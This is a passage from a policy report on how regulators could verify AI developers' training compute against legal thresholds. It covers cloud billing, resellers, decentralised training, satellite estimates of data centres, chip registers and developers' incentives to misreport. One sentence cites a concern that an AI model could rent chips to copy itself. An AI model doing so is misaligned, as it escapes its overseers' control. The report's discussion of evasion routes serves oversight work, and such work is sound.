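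Reporting to a central body would avoid this. Seferis and Fist propose a scheme in which providers could report large jobs to a regulator, using an identifier in place of the customer's name. The regulator would add up the compute for jobs with the same identifier. In the example it would get 1.2 × 10^26, and no provider would learn about the others.

Seferis and Fist conclude that detecting structuring is probably feasible. They base this on an analysis of scenarios and on the assumptions that fewer than ten cloud providers can run the largest training jobs, that providers know who their customers are, and that providers will report large jobs. They say this reporting is only partly in place and that the main obstacle is political, because the US, the EU and China would have to coordinate.

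Even then, the customer that trained three separate models would have the same total. Kryś and colleagues suggest monitoring how much data a group of machines exchanges with the outside and which internet addresses it contacts. If two providers' logs showed regular transfers between their data centres at matching times, the machines were probably training one model. Neither provider could easily tell this from its own logs alone. The regulator could also ask the developer whether it trained one model or three, and compare the answer with the logs.

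### How far training across distant sites has come

Chips at different sites can share a run through data parallelism. Each site holds a full copy of the model and trains it on a different part of the data. The sites then combine their changes, and every copy continues from the same updated weights. Traditionally, sites combine changes after every small batch of data, which requires an extremely fast network. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 this way over typical home connections would take 5,000 years.

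DiLoCo, a method published in 2023, lets sites train alone for much longer, up to 500 steps, before they exchange their accumulated changes. This reduces communication by a factor of 500 with a small loss of quality, which grows with the number of sites. According to Epoch AI, going from one site to eight has the same effect as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. A developer that split its run among eight providers would therefore need, and be billed for, about 50% more compute to get an equally good model.

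Large developers have faster private links between their data centres and already train across several of them. Kryś and colleagues give OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Google's Gemini 1.5 as examples, although the distances between the sites are not public. In *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, Epoch AI sketches a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites spanning thousands of kilometres, but expects developers to build single sites of several gigawatts first. Google DeepMind and Google Research continue to work on low-communication methods, and presented a version designed to be resilient in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026).

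Much smaller groups use similar methods to train models over the ordinary internet, on chips that many participants contribute. This is usually called decentralised training. *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025) describes a model with 72 billion parameters that up to 20 participants at a time trained on about a trillion tokens. By the usual formula:

6 × 72 billion × 1 trillion ≈ 4.3 × 10^23 operations

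The paper calls this the largest collaborative run of its kind, about seven times the size of INTELLECT-1, an earlier model from the company Prime Intellect. The new model scored 61% on a widely used multiple-choice test, compared with 33% for INTELLECT-1. But Epoch AI estimates that the largest earlier runs used up to 6 × 10^23 operations, so whether this one is a record may depend on the measure used. *DiLoCoX* (2025) reports pre-training a larger model, with 107 billion parameters, over a one-gigabit-per-second network, but the parameter count alone isn't enough to work out how much compute that took.

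The table compares these runs with the legal thresholds. The last two rows are Epoch AI's estimates of what two hypothetical networks could do. One would match the peak speed of Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins. The other would have as much money invested in hardware as Bitcoin.

| Run or network | Operations | Compared with 10^25 | Compared with 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
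| INTELLECT-1 | 6 × 10^22 | 170 times smaller | 1,700 times smaller |
| The 72-billion-parameter model | 4.3 × 10^23 | 23 times smaller | 230 times smaller |
| Top of Epoch AI's range for earlier runs | 6 × 10^23 | 17 times smaller | 170 times smaller |
| Network like Folding@home, for 100 days | 2 × 10^25 | Twice as large | 5 times smaller |
| Network on the scale of Bitcoin | 3 × 10^27 | 300 times larger | 30 times larger |

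Epoch AI found that the compute of decentralised runs had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for the leading models. It doesn't expect them to catch up this decade, mainly because it would be hard to gather enough chips. But the legal thresholds are fixed and much closer. If the largest decentralised runs kept growing twentyfold a year from 6 × 10^23 FLOP in December 2025, they would pass 10^25 after about 11 months and 10^26 after about 20. This is only an extrapolation, and growth that fast could easily stop.

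Cloud records would be of little use for checking such a run. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2 with reinforcement learning on more than 800 machines or groups of machines. If each belonged to a different cloud customer, k would have to be at least 800, and providers would have to report almost everyone. The machines that generated practice answers used four times as much compute as those that adjusted the weights, so most of the work would have looked like ordinary use of a finished model.

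These projects recruit participants openly and several publish their progress, so a regulator could learn about a run without any bills. It might have more trouble deciding who the developer is. Kryś and colleagues found in 2025 that no training network was yet fully decentralised, so a regulator could still start with a company or a central server.

### Rules that define a cluster by its site

Executive Order 14110 defined a cluster as machines at a single site, so a developer that split its chips between two sites for lack of power could have avoided the cluster rules unintentionally. The September 2024 draft allowed a cluster to span several sites, but only if they were connected by links faster than 300 gigabits per second. The network in *DiLoCoX* ran at 1 gigabit per second, so machines training together over such a network would not have counted as one cluster under the draft either.

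Ansari warns that if distributed training keeps growing, governments could lose the ability to detect the largest runs physically within a decade, because those runs would no longer need one huge building. Billing records are less vulnerable because providers charge for accelerator-hours wherever the chips are and however slowly they communicate. A rule could therefore add up all the capacity that one customer rents across every site. The remote-access rule of November 2026 already does this for linked data centres. Dropping the requirement that the data centres be linked would close the gap that low-communication training opens, but it would also count together chips that never worked on the same model.

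## Who is the customer when capacity is resold?

A rule that adds up everything one customer rents depends on knowing who the customer is, and the name on a cloud bill isn't always the developer's. Large cloud companies sometimes act as resellers, renting chips from smaller cloud companies and then renting them to developers. The company that runs the chips bills the reseller and may never deal with the developer.

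### From the building to the developer

A full chain has six roles: the owner of the building, the owner of the chips, the cloud provider that runs them, a reseller or marketplace, the account holder who signs the contract, and the developer. One company often fills several of these.

According to Reuters' *CoreWeave to offer compute capacity in Google's new cloud deal with OpenAI* (2025), CoreWeave, a specialised cloud company, was to supply computing capacity to Google Cloud, which would resell it to OpenAI along with some of Google's own. Reuters relied on unnamed sources, and all three companies declined to comment. OpenAI reportedly needed the capacity for services like ChatGPT, so training may have used little of it, but the bills would look the same whether the capacity was used for training or for running services. The table shows what each party in such a chain would probably know.

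| Party | Bill or contract | Can it measure the chips' work? | Does it know the developer's name? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building owner | Lease, perhaps electricity | Only through the building's power use | Not necessarily |
| CoreWeave | Its bill to Google | Yes, at least power and network traffic | Not from the bill |
| Google Cloud | CoreWeave's bill and its own bill to OpenAI | Only as far as CoreWeave gives it access | Yes |
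| OpenAI | Google's bill | Yes | Yes, and it knows which model the chips worked on |

A regulator that wants both measurements and a name may therefore have to ask two companies and match their answers.

Financial Express' *Anthropic’s $35 billion Lambda Deal*, which cites the Wall Street Journal, describes a contract that involves more companies on the data centre side. Hut 8, a bitcoin mining company, is building the data centre in Texas and will operate it. Nvidia holds the lease. Lambda, a cloud provider, bought the chips from Nvidia and sells the capacity to Anthropic. Lambda would be the best company to ask, since it has the chips and knows which customer it bills. Hut 8 might be less help. In July it announced that an unnamed company had leased the whole campus, and that tenant was apparently Nvidia rather than Anthropic.

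The user of a site in Vineland, New Jersey, is less certain. The cloud company Nebius leases space there on a campus that the French company DataOne is building, according to Futuriom's *Nebius' Monster Microsoft Deal Fuels Further Expansion* (2025). Epoch AI's *Microsoft-Nebius New Jersey* (2026) lists Nebius as the owner of the chips and "Microsoft (likely)" as the user. It estimates that the site has the computing power of 57,000 H100s, which could perform 10^26 operations in about 51 days at 40% utilisation. Microsoft could train its own model on the site's chips or rent them to another developer, and Nebius's bill wouldn't show which.

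The bill may not show how much capacity Microsoft used. The Energy Mag's *Microsoft Committed $7 Billion Upfront in Nebius AI Deal* (2026) reports that Microsoft committed to pay up to $17.4 billion over five years, regardless of how much capacity it uses.

### Counting hours twice, or not at all

Suppose a developer rents 20 million H100-hours from a large cloud company, which rents them from a smaller one. If both companies report the developer's hours, the regulator sees 40 million. At 16-bit precision, this raises the ceiling on the developer's compute from 7 × 10^25 to 1.4 × 10^26 operations. The regulator then can't rule out that the developer crossed 10^26, as it could have with the correct count.

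To calculate OpenAI's total correctly, the regulator needs CoreWeave to separate the hours it sold to Google from those it sold directly to OpenAI. Ignoring the smaller company's reports wouldn't work, because besides supplying Google, CoreWeave had direct contracts with OpenAI worth up to $15.9 billion, according to Reuters. Suppose, with invented figures, that CoreWeave sold OpenAI 20 million hours directly and another 20 million through Google, which added 10 million from its own chips. OpenAI's true total would be 50 million. If CoreWeave attributed all 40 million of its hours to OpenAI and Google reported 30 million, the regulator would count 70 million. If the regulator discarded CoreWeave's report, it would count only 30 million.

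Hours can also go uncounted. The smaller company might report only that its customer is another cloud provider, while that provider reports only the chips in its own buildings and assumes someone else reports the rest. Suppose a developer uses 56 million H100-hours for one model, 20 million in its own name and 36 million through this kind of resale. A regulator who saw only the bill for the 20 million hours would calculate a ceiling of 7 × 10^25 and might clear the developer, although the true ceiling is 2 × 10^26.

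Developers can also become resellers. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* draws on conversations with brokers who arrange deals between buyers and sellers of GPU capacity. If a developer pays for 40 million H100-hours and sublets 15 million, the ceiling on its training compute is 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP based on its bill, but only 8.9 × 10^25 FLOP based on the hours it kept. The company that used the sublet hours doesn't appear on the cloud provider's bill.

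### What the order asked of resellers

Section 4.2(c)(ii) of *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) would have required American cloud providers to forbid a foreign reseller from selling their services unless it reported every large training run by its own foreign customers. The reseller would send each report to the provider, which would pass it to the Commerce Department. The minimum contents were the same as for the provider's own reports and didn't include accelerator-hours.

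Section 4.2(d) told Commerce to propose identity checks. Foreign resellers would have to verify any foreign person who opened or kept an account, and Commerce had to specify the documents they needed from lessees and sub-lessees. Resellers would also keep records of:

- the customer's name and address
- the means and source of payment, including the bank and any card number or cryptocurrency wallet address
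- the email address and telephone contact used to verify the customer's identity
- the internet addresses from which anyone used or administered the account, with the date and time of each access.

The reporting duty may not have reached as far down the chain of resellers as the identity checks. It covered a foreign person who "transacts with the foreign reseller" to conduct a training run. Suppose a reseller in Singapore rented chips to a second reseller in Malaysia, which rented them to a developer. The Singapore reseller could argue that it had nothing to report, because its customer wasn't training a model.

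BIS's January 2024 proposal would have made American providers enforce the identity checks. Under the proposal, a provider could do business only with foreign resellers that had a written programme for identifying customers, and had to give Commerce a copy of that programme within ten days of a request. If evidence showed that a reseller wasn't following its programme, the provider had to end the relationship within 30 days. Resellers had to keep the identity records for two years after an account closed or a customer last used it.

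The order's reseller clauses don't mention American resellers, but BIS's proposal would have treated them as cloud providers that had to check customers' identities and report training runs themselves. If Google had resold CoreWeave's capacity to a French developer, Google would have had to report any covered training run. CoreWeave might also have had to verify the developer's identity, because the exemption for accounts opened by Americans would have ended once the customer resold any part of the account to a foreign person. The cloud providers' reports would still not have covered American developers.

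### Marketplaces and brokers

On a GPU marketplace, customers rent machines from many chip owners, often for short periods. The marketplace operator may own none of the chips. Brokers do similar work for larger blocks of capacity, but negotiate privately.

A customer may not have to prove much about itself. When Commerce asked in 2021 how cloud providers identified customers, commenters said there was no standard set of details, although providers normally required an email address and a payment method. Commerce never finalised the rules that would have required more, and marketplaces that compete on convenience have little reason to ask for more voluntarily. Egan and Heim also raise the possibility that an AI model could try to rent chips to copy itself, so they want providers to confirm that each account belongs to a legal entity.

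Anonymity matters less if the marketplace can't supply enough chips. On 1,000 H100s at 40% utilisation, 10^26 operations would take eight years. Finishing in 90 days would take about 32,000 H100s. Conventional training would also require a fast network between them, which machines from many separate owners don't have. Low-communication methods reduce the need for that network, but the largest known runs over the ordinary internet used less than a hundredth of 10^26 operations. A run above the American threshold on an open marketplace is therefore unrealistic for now.

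The EU threshold of 10^25 is easier to reach. It would take 1,000 H100s about ten months, or 3,200 about 90 days. A broker might find that many in a single data centre, particularly if a developer had rented more than it needed. The training would then run on an ordinary cluster, and the cloud provider would have a complete record of the hours, but under the wrong customer's name.

### An unnamed customer in Norway

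A contract announced in August 2026 shows how little outsiders may learn about a developer that rents abroad. The cloud startup Volta said it had signed a six-year, $10 billion deal to supply an AI lab from a data centre in Norway, in partnership with the bitcoin miner Bitdeer. Volta's chief executive declined to name the lab. *Anthropic inks US$10 billion computing deal with new cloud startup*, a Bloomberg report in The Business Times, identifies it as Anthropic, citing people familiar with the matter. Anthropic and Bitdeer declined to comment.

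Volta has confirmed the contract, the partner and the site, but only unnamed sources have identified the developer. The report doesn't suggest that anyone is hiding a training run, and companies often keep customers' names confidential for commercial reasons. NDTV Profit's *What Are AI Neoclouds* describes a similar case, in which the Australian company Sharon AI has a $1.32 billion contract with an undisclosed AI lab and is building in New Zealand.

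The Norwegian site is large enough to matter for compute thresholds. Volta puts the site's capacity at 133 megawatts and plans to install Nvidia's newest chips. Even if these chips were no more efficient than those in Vineland, and the 133 megawatts included cooling, the site could hold the equivalent of about 108,000 H100s. At 40% utilisation, that many could perform 10^26 operations in about 27 days. A regulator could find the building from satellite images, but would need Volta, Bitdeer or the developer to say who was using it.

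### Finding the company behind the account

The beneficial ownership check in the January 2024 proposal could have missed the people behind an account. For example, five investors with 20% each would all fall below its 25% ownership threshold. The provider would then have to decide who had "substantial control", a term BIS was still asking commenters to help define.

Beneficial ownership also concerns who owns the account holder, while a compute check needs to establish who uses the chips. If a regulator looked up Volta's owners, it would find Volta's investors, not the lab that uses the chips in Norway. Looking up owners helps when a developer secretly owns the account holder, but not when the account holder is an independent reseller.

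A rule could instead require every seller to name the end user. Section 4.2(c)(ii) came close to this for foreign resellers, but it made them send their customers' names to their supplier. Cloud companies might resist that because the supplier can also be a competitor. To avoid this problem, resellers could report directly to the regulator.

Building owners have begun to need the same information. A law firm warns in a briefing on Mondaq that data centre operators that only house other companies' servers may be liable under American export controls for what their tenants and sub-tenants do. It advises operators to know who owns the GPUs in their buildings, who has access to them and for what purpose.

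To prevent double counting, legislators could require the company that runs the chips to report each cluster's total hours and its direct customers. Resellers would report who received the hours next, using the same cluster identifier. The regulator would then count each hour once, under the last customer in the chain. In the example with invented figures, it would recognise that CoreWeave and Google had both reported the same 20 million hours, and would get the correct total of 50 million.

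The last name could still be false. Microsoft and Google develop models themselves, so either could plausibly claim to have used resold hours for its own work. A company that runs the chips from another country might also refuse to report, and the regulator would then have to get the information from a reseller within its jurisdiction.

A shell company could sign the contract and declare itself the end user. Avellar and Grunewald describe software that searches corporate filings for hidden links between a buyer and a restricted company. They rate stricter customer checks of this kind as moderately effective, but note that they can't monitor what happens after a sale. They give a low rating to comparing a customer's declared use with its normal line of business. A company with no history that orders tens of thousands of accelerators should attract attention, but it isn't necessarily a front.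 Volta was about seven months old when it announced its $10 billion contract.

Tracing the payments may work better. If an H100 costs $2 an hour, 70 million hours cost $140 million, and a shell company has to get that money from someone. Investigators could start with the payment records in section 4.2(d), and the access records might show people logging in from the developer's offices. A careful developer could route its connections through other machines and its payments through several banks, but each extra step would involve more people who might talk.

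Sellers also need a reason to check who their resellers' customers are. Avellar and Grunewald explain that under American export rules, chip makers and server builders are not responsible for what a reseller's customers do unless they know the reseller intends to divert the chips. Sellers can't escape liability by ignoring warning signs, and the January 2024 proposal had a similar standard for cloud providers. Such a standard discourages sellers from overlooking an obvious front company, but a well-prepared one might show no warning signs.

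Visiting the customer isn't foolproof either. In a 2026 indictment that Avellar and Grunewald describe, prosecutors accuse three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro of conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, the scheme replaced equipment that had already left with non-working replica servers that had manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers. One of the men allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm during the inspection.

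## What checks a developer that owns its chips?

Even in a long chain of resellers, someone bills for the chip hours. But a developer that trains on its own chips pays for them once, and after that no outside company has a reason to count how long they run.

Suppose the imagined developer with the 8 × 10^25 model had bought its accelerators. It would need about 26,000 H100s to complete the 56 million H100-hours in 90 days, and its own logs would be the only record of those hours. A regulator who knew how many chips the developer owned could still calculate a compute ceiling, but it would be looser than one based on a cloud bill, because the developer could use its own chips all year. At their 16-bit peak, 26,000 H100s could perform 2 × 10^26 operations in 90 days and about 8 × 10^26 in a year.

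### What a cluster report adds

Executive Order 14110 did not require anyone besides the developer to report a training run on the developer's own chips. The closest substitute was the cluster report under section 4.2(a)(ii), as printed in the Federal Register, which had to include a cluster's existence, location and total computing power, but not how it was used.

Even so, if a company had reported a cluster but no large training run, Commerce could have asked what the chips were doing. Officials could also have used the cluster's reported location to look for other evidence, such as building permits and electricity records.

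The threshold for these reports was 10^20 operations per second. In H100s at their 16-bit peak:

10^20 ÷ (9.89 × 10^14) ≈ 101,000 chips

At 40% utilisation, a cluster of that size performs 10^26 operations in about 29 days. A cluster half the size needs about 58 days, which is still short for a large training run, and its owner wouldn't have had to report it. Heim and colleagues acknowledged that the threshold would miss some clusters capable of training the most advanced models, but they thought the reports would still help the government identify the companies that mattered.

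xAI's first Memphis site came very close to the reporting threshold. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026) puts the site at the equivalent of 100,000 H100s in September 2024. Their combined 16-bit peak is 9.89 × 10^19 operations per second, about 1% below the threshold. The order didn't rule out using 8-bit numbers, which would double the peak, and xAI would then clearly have had to report.

### A threshold that catches slower runs

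To catch every plausible run, a cluster threshold has to be based on the longest time a developer would be willing to spend on one. The table uses a run of 10^26 operations at 40% utilisation and includes the two durations from the research on structuring, 100 days as typical and 18 months as the longest a leading developer would accept.

The last column counts the sites that were operating on 11 June 2026 according to a table by Epoch AI, which tracks large AI data centres. The table gives their capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same combined 8-bit peak. The count relies on the assumption that each site's 16-bit peak is half its 8-bit peak.

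| Longest run the threshold catches | Peak operations per second | H100s at 16-bit peak | Tracked sites above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 days | 10^20 | 101,000 | 25 |
| 58 days | 5 × 10^19 | 51,000 | 34 |
| 100 days | 2.9 × 10^19 | 29,000 | 39 |
| 18 months | 5.3 × 10^18 | 5,300 | 39, plus an unknown number of smaller sites |

Lowering the threshold to cover runs of 100 days would therefore add 14 sites to the 25 that already exceed the current one. This seems manageable, especially since a few companies own most of them. But those 39 are all the operating sites in the table, and smaller sites missing from it could make the true increase larger. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) generally includes a site only if it will need about 100 megawatts when complete, with a lower cutoff outside the United States.

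A cluster of 5,300 H100s needs only about 7 megawatts, judging by Colossus 1's power use per chip in 2024. Nobody seems to have a complete list of sites that small. The EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP would be even harder to cover, since 530 H100s could reach it in 18 months.

The count is also approximate for legal purposes, because Epoch AI treats buildings less than about 10 kilometres apart as one data centre, whether or not a network joins them, while the order required a fast network within a single data centre. A rule based on the total number of accelerators a company owns could avoid arguments about what counts as a cluster.

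### Estimating capacity from outside

Owners report their own clusters, so a regulator needs a way to find any that an owner left out or understated. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how researchers estimate a site's capacity without the owner's help.

Researchers start with news reports, permits and satellite images. AI data centres give off so much heat that much of their cooling equipment has to stand outside, and rows of backup generators and an electrical substation help distinguish them from warehouses. The researchers count the cooling units and their fans, estimate how much heat the units can remove, and use that to calculate the power available to the computers. They divide this by the power each chip needs, including its share of the servers and network, to get the number of chips. If they don't know which chips the site uses, they infer the type from what the owner was buying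 at the time.

Images of one Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, showed seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model's estimate of the building's cooling capacity was 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly what the water flow in a permit document implied.

Other estimates are less reliable. Epoch AI's researchers once mistook the air-cooled equipment at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for evaporative cooling towers and estimated its power at 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Standard Amazon buildings have no obvious fans outside, yet can contain tens of thousands of accelerators. Epoch AI expects 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Its estimates of computing capacity are less certain when the researchers also have to guess which chip is installed.

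That range matters for sites near a threshold. A site estimated at 101,000 H100-equivalents could easily have 72,000 or 141,000. About 11 of the 39 operating sites fall within this range, so whether their owners had to report couldn't be determined from the images alone.

Other researchers can reach different conclusions about the same sites. *Data Centers 2026*, from the newsletter datacenterrichness, notes that Epoch AI expected Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, to be the first to reach a gigawatt, while the research firm SemiAnalysis ranked it fourth. SemiAnalysis sells its model instead of publishing it, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. This makes it hard for outsiders to work out why its ranking differs from Epoch AI's.

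Outside estimates have already contradicted an owner's claim. In January 2026, as 3DTested reported, Elon Musk presented xAI's second Memphis site, Colossus 2, as a one-gigawatt facility. Epoch AI replied that the site had only about 350 megawatts of cooling, too little to run the advertised 550,000 chips at full power even in winter. But Musk was exaggerating the site's capacity, and a company that wanted to hide a cluster would make satellite images of it harder to interpret. Baker and colleagues list such images among the less robust supplements to other verification methods.

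### A compute ceiling for Colossus 2

By June 2026, Colossus 2 had grown to the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s, with an 8-bit peak of 2.2 × 10^21 operations per second, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026). Over 90 days, that gives a compute ceiling of:

2.2 × 10^21 × 7,776,000 seconds ≈ 1.7 × 10^28 operations

This ceiling is about 170 times the American threshold and 1,700 times the European one. If the estimate is off by up to a factor of 1.4, the ceiling could be between 1.2 × 10^28 and 2.4 × 10^28, still far above both thresholds. With 16-bit numbers, it would be about 86 times the American threshold.

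At 40% utilisation and 8-bit precision, the whole site could train a 10^26-operation model in about 32 hours. The owner could also train it on 1.5% of the site over 90 days, leaving the rest for other work. The regulator would learn from the ceiling that the owner could train many such models, but not whether it trained any.

Public capacity estimates couldn't rule out a training run above 10^26 operations even at the smallest operating site in the June table, in Sines, Portugal. That site had the equivalent of about 32,000 H100s, which could perform at most 4.9 × 10^26 operations in 90 days at 8-bit precision.

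Capacity figures also go out of date quickly. Colossus 2 had the equivalent of 278,000 H100s in January and four times as many by mid-June. A regulator using a six-month-old report would have calculated a ceiling that was far too low.

### Power, accounts and chip sales

An electricity bill is the closest substitute for the missing cloud bill, because a separate company measures the customer's use and charges for it. The sources for Colossus 1 include a disclosure by its electricity provider. But an owner can generate its own power, as xAI did when it installed gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi to get Colossus 2 running quickly. The local utility's bills wouldn't include that electricity, though turbines normally require air-quality permits, which are often public.

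Total energy use is too coarse a measure to reveal one training run at a site as large as Colossus 2. At full capacity, its computers would use about 2,040 gigawatt-hours in 90 days. A run of 10^26 operations at 40% utilisation would need roughly 30 gigawatt-hours. Epoch AI estimates that average power use at large AI data centres is typically 60–80% of capacity. Over 90 days, the difference between 60% and 80% at Colossus 2 is about 400 gigawatt-hours, enough for 13 such runs.

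Company filings can confirm that a large cluster exists. Before selling shares to the public, an American company has to file a detailed description of its business, and false statements in it can lead to lawsuits. SpaceX's filing gave chip counts for successive phases of Colossus 2, totaling at least 440,000, and the researchers used these counts to check their estimates from images.

Financial accounts are less helpful for checking smaller clusters. The first 100,000 H100s at Colossus 1 cost an estimated $5.3 billion, including the building. At the same cost per chip, 5,300 H100s would cost about $280 million, which a company the size of Meta could include in a much larger total without mentioning it. The published cost estimates aren't an independent check either, because Epoch AI calculates them from power capacity, at about $38 billion per gigawatt.

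Chip makers' sales records can show how many accelerators a company bought, wherever it put them. Epoch AI compares the sites it tracks with its estimates of chip sales to find out how much computing capacity it is missing. In December 2026, it estimated that the tracked sites held 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%.

Sales records could show that a small company that rents no chips owns too few to perform 10^26 operations in a year. It would need at least 3,200 H100s running at their 16-bit peak, or 1,600 if it might have used 8-bit numbers. Such records don't exist in the same form when a company designs its own chips. Google uses its own TPUs, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers* describes a site in Inner Mongolia where Huawei runs its own Ascend chips. To check these companies, a regulator would need records from the factory that made the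 chips.

### Registering and locating chips

A chip register would make sales records more systematic. Heim and colleagues suggest that governments require companies to report every sale or transfer of the most advanced AI chips, partly to check whether owners have declared their clusters. If the register listed 26,000 H100s under a company's name but the company had declared 10,000, the company would have to account for the other 16,000.

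Scher and Thiergart also prefer tracking chips to searching for hidden data centres. Only a few companies make advanced chips, so governments can monitor the chips from the factory onwards. A search for data centres could miss distributed training, which lets several ordinary-looking sites work as one. They warn that collections of about 5,000 chips may need monitoring if someone tries to evade a ban on large training runs. That is close to the 5,300 H100s that could reach 10^26 operations in 18 months.

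A register entry becomes wrong if someone moves a chip without reporting it. Inspectors could visit, count the chips and install cameras to make sure no one removes any. They could start immediately, but the owner would have to let them in.

A remote check would require less access. A server at a known location sends a chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret digital key. Since no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply proves that the chip holding the key is nearby. But if someone extracts the key, another device could sign replies in the chip's place, so Scher and Thiergart think chips would need better protection against tampering.

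Even with a perfect register, the regulator would still have to check which jobs the chips ran.

### When owner and user differ

A cluster report can also name a company that isn't the one using the chips. xAI, which now operates as SpaceXAI, owns the chips at Colossus 1, but in May 2026 Anthropic agreed to use all of the site's capacity. A regulator who attributed the capacity to its owner would calculate a ceiling for the wrong developer. But SpaceXAI is now a cloud provider for Anthropic, so it should have a record of the capacity it supplied.

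Colossus 2 is harder to check because SpaceXAI uses part of it and rents out the rest. A regulator could subtract the outside customers' hours from the total to estimate the most compute SpaceXAI could have used on its own models. But if customers used 95% of the site, the remaining 5% could still perform 8.6 × 10^26 operations in 90 days at its 8-bit peak, so the subtraction wouldn't rule out a large training run by SpaceXAI.

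A developer can also own its chips but lease the building. Globaia has data on an xAI cluster in Atlanta with about 11,000 H100s and 1,400 older chips. xAI occupies only part of the building, so the cooling equipment on the outside can't show how much power its machines use. The landlord might know xAI's power use if it meters each tenant separately, but it has no reason to record accelerator-hours.

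In a joint venture, the usefulness of the records depends on how the partners divide the costs. Suppose a developer and an investment fund jointly own a company that runs a cluster. If the developer pays the company for each hour it uses, the fund has a reason to check the recorded hours. If the developer gets all the capacity for a fixed yearly payment, the fund may not care how many hours the chips ran.

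A merger can also turn an outside customer into an internal one, even if the chips and the training jobs stay the same. According to *xAI's Colossus Cluster*, from the newsletter measuredai, the coding company Cursor used Colossus 2 for reinforcement learning on its Composer model and gave SpaceX data and intellectual property instead of cash. Cursor may therefore not have received an ordinary bill even as an outside customer. In June 2026, SpaceX announced that it would buy Cursor for $60 billion in shares.

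### Treating internal supply as a sale

Heim and colleagues recommend that governments treat compute supplied internally like a sale. Google's data-centre operations would then have to keep the same records on Google's model developers as on Anthropic. Meta would have to keep records on its own developers even if it had no outside customers.

This would affect a large share of the biggest sites. Google, Meta or Alibaba owned 12 of the 25 sites above 101,000 H100-equivalents in June 2026, and Epoch AI's table listed no outside user for any of them. Some of the Google sites, whose users the table leaves blank, may also serve cloud customers.

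An internal record could have some of the value of a bill if the company charges its teams for computing, because a team with a fixed budget would probably object to paying for hours it never received. But the team and whoever charges it work for the same company, and management can decide what the final record contains. Outsiders would therefore have less reason to trust that record than a bill that a separate company issued and collected.

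Heim and colleagues call for extra outside scrutiny when the developer and the compute provider are the same company or have close financial ties. They suggest spot checks and a whistleblower scheme. In the longer term, governments could license compute providers and require them to be sufficiently independent of their customers. A company that broke the rules could lose its licence or its access to advanced chips.

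Treating internal supply as a sale wouldn't have been enough under the Commerce Department's January 2024 proposal, because Google's cloud business would have been supplying Google itself, an American company. The recommendation would work only if the rules also covered domestic customers, as Heim and colleagues proposed.

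## When does a developer gain by misreporting?

There is no public case of a false compute report, so the argument for checking these figures rests on developers' motives. The most obvious reason to underreport is to avoid the duties that apply above a threshold. Evaluations and audits cost money, and a developer that delays a release by two months to finish them may lose customers to a rival.

A low figure can also hide things from competitors and governments:

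- **Capability.** A company may not want others to know how much larger its new model is than the last one.
- **Chip access.** A Chinese developer that reported 10^26 operations would invite questions about where it got the accelerators.
- **Methods.** If a developer releases a model with 70 billion parameters and reports 6.3 × 10^24 operations, a rival can apply the usual formula and work out that it trained on about 15 trillion tokens.

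A developer can usually protect these secrets by publishing nothing, and it doesn't need to lie to a regulator that keeps reports confidential. Chip access is the exception, because the developer wants to hide it from the government itself.

Developers also have reasons to report too much. A huge training run impresses investors and recruits, as Elon Musk's one-gigawatt claim for Colossus 2 was meant to do. A cautious company just below a threshold might report a figure above it, because unnecessary paperwork is safer than risking a fine. It might also want to be seen as a developer that regulators take seriously.

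The same developer can have reasons to both overstate and understate its training compute, and can tell investors a large number and the regulator a small one. Comparing the two statements would be an easy way to check for this.

### False figures, favourable estimates and smaller models

The imagined developer's report of 8 × 10^25 operations implies 40% utilisation on its 56 million H100-hours. If its engineers measured 52%, the company is lying, because the true total is about 1.04 × 10^26.

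If nobody measured utilisation, the company could choose 40% because it is within the normal range and gives a convenient answer. It could even defend a lower figure, such as the 15% to 35% that Epoch AI assumes for pre-training, which would put the total between 3 × 10^25 and 7 × 10^25. Those assumptions are reasonable for an outsider with no access to the chips, but a developer can measure its own utilisation. The European guidelines ask for the developer's best judgement, so a company that avoids measuring in order to keep a favourable assumption is arguably breaking them, though that motive would be hard to prove.

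The developer could also stop training at 9.5 × 10^25. Its report would then be true, and a perfect cloud record would confirm it. Legislators may regret losing oversight of a model almost as capable as one above the threshold, but they would have to change the threshold to fix that.

### Who gains most

A developer has more to gain from a small adjustment to its reported compute if its model is close to the threshold of 10^26 operations. The table shows what it would take to report just under that threshold. The last column assumes that the chips actually ran at 40% utilisation and that the regulator has a complete bill.

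| True compute | Share the developer must leave out | Utilisation it would have to claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 × 10^26 | 5% | 38% |
| 1.3 × 10^26 | 23% | 31% |
| 2 × 10^26 | 50% | 20% |
| 5 × 10^26 | 80% | 8% |

The training run in the last row is about the size of xAI's Grok 4 run, which Epoch AI lists as the largest known. The developer in that row could hardly blame low utilisation, since 8% is far below the normal range for training, but it could still claim that most of the hours went to other work.

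A company that already has a model above 10^26 operations gains less by hiding the next one, because it is already a frontier developer under the state laws and, if it is large, has already written its safety framework. The temptation is strongest for a company whose first model of this size is slightly over the threshold.

There will probably be more such companies. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) extrapolates past trends to project about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The 2030 number is very uncertain, with alternative scenarios ranging from 61 to 528. In all of them, though, the largest runs move further above the threshold, and smaller developers reach it.

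### Looking for models just below the line

If many developers understated their compute or trained smaller models to avoid a threshold, models should cluster just below it, with a gap just above. Economists call this bunching and look for it around income levels where a tax rate changes.

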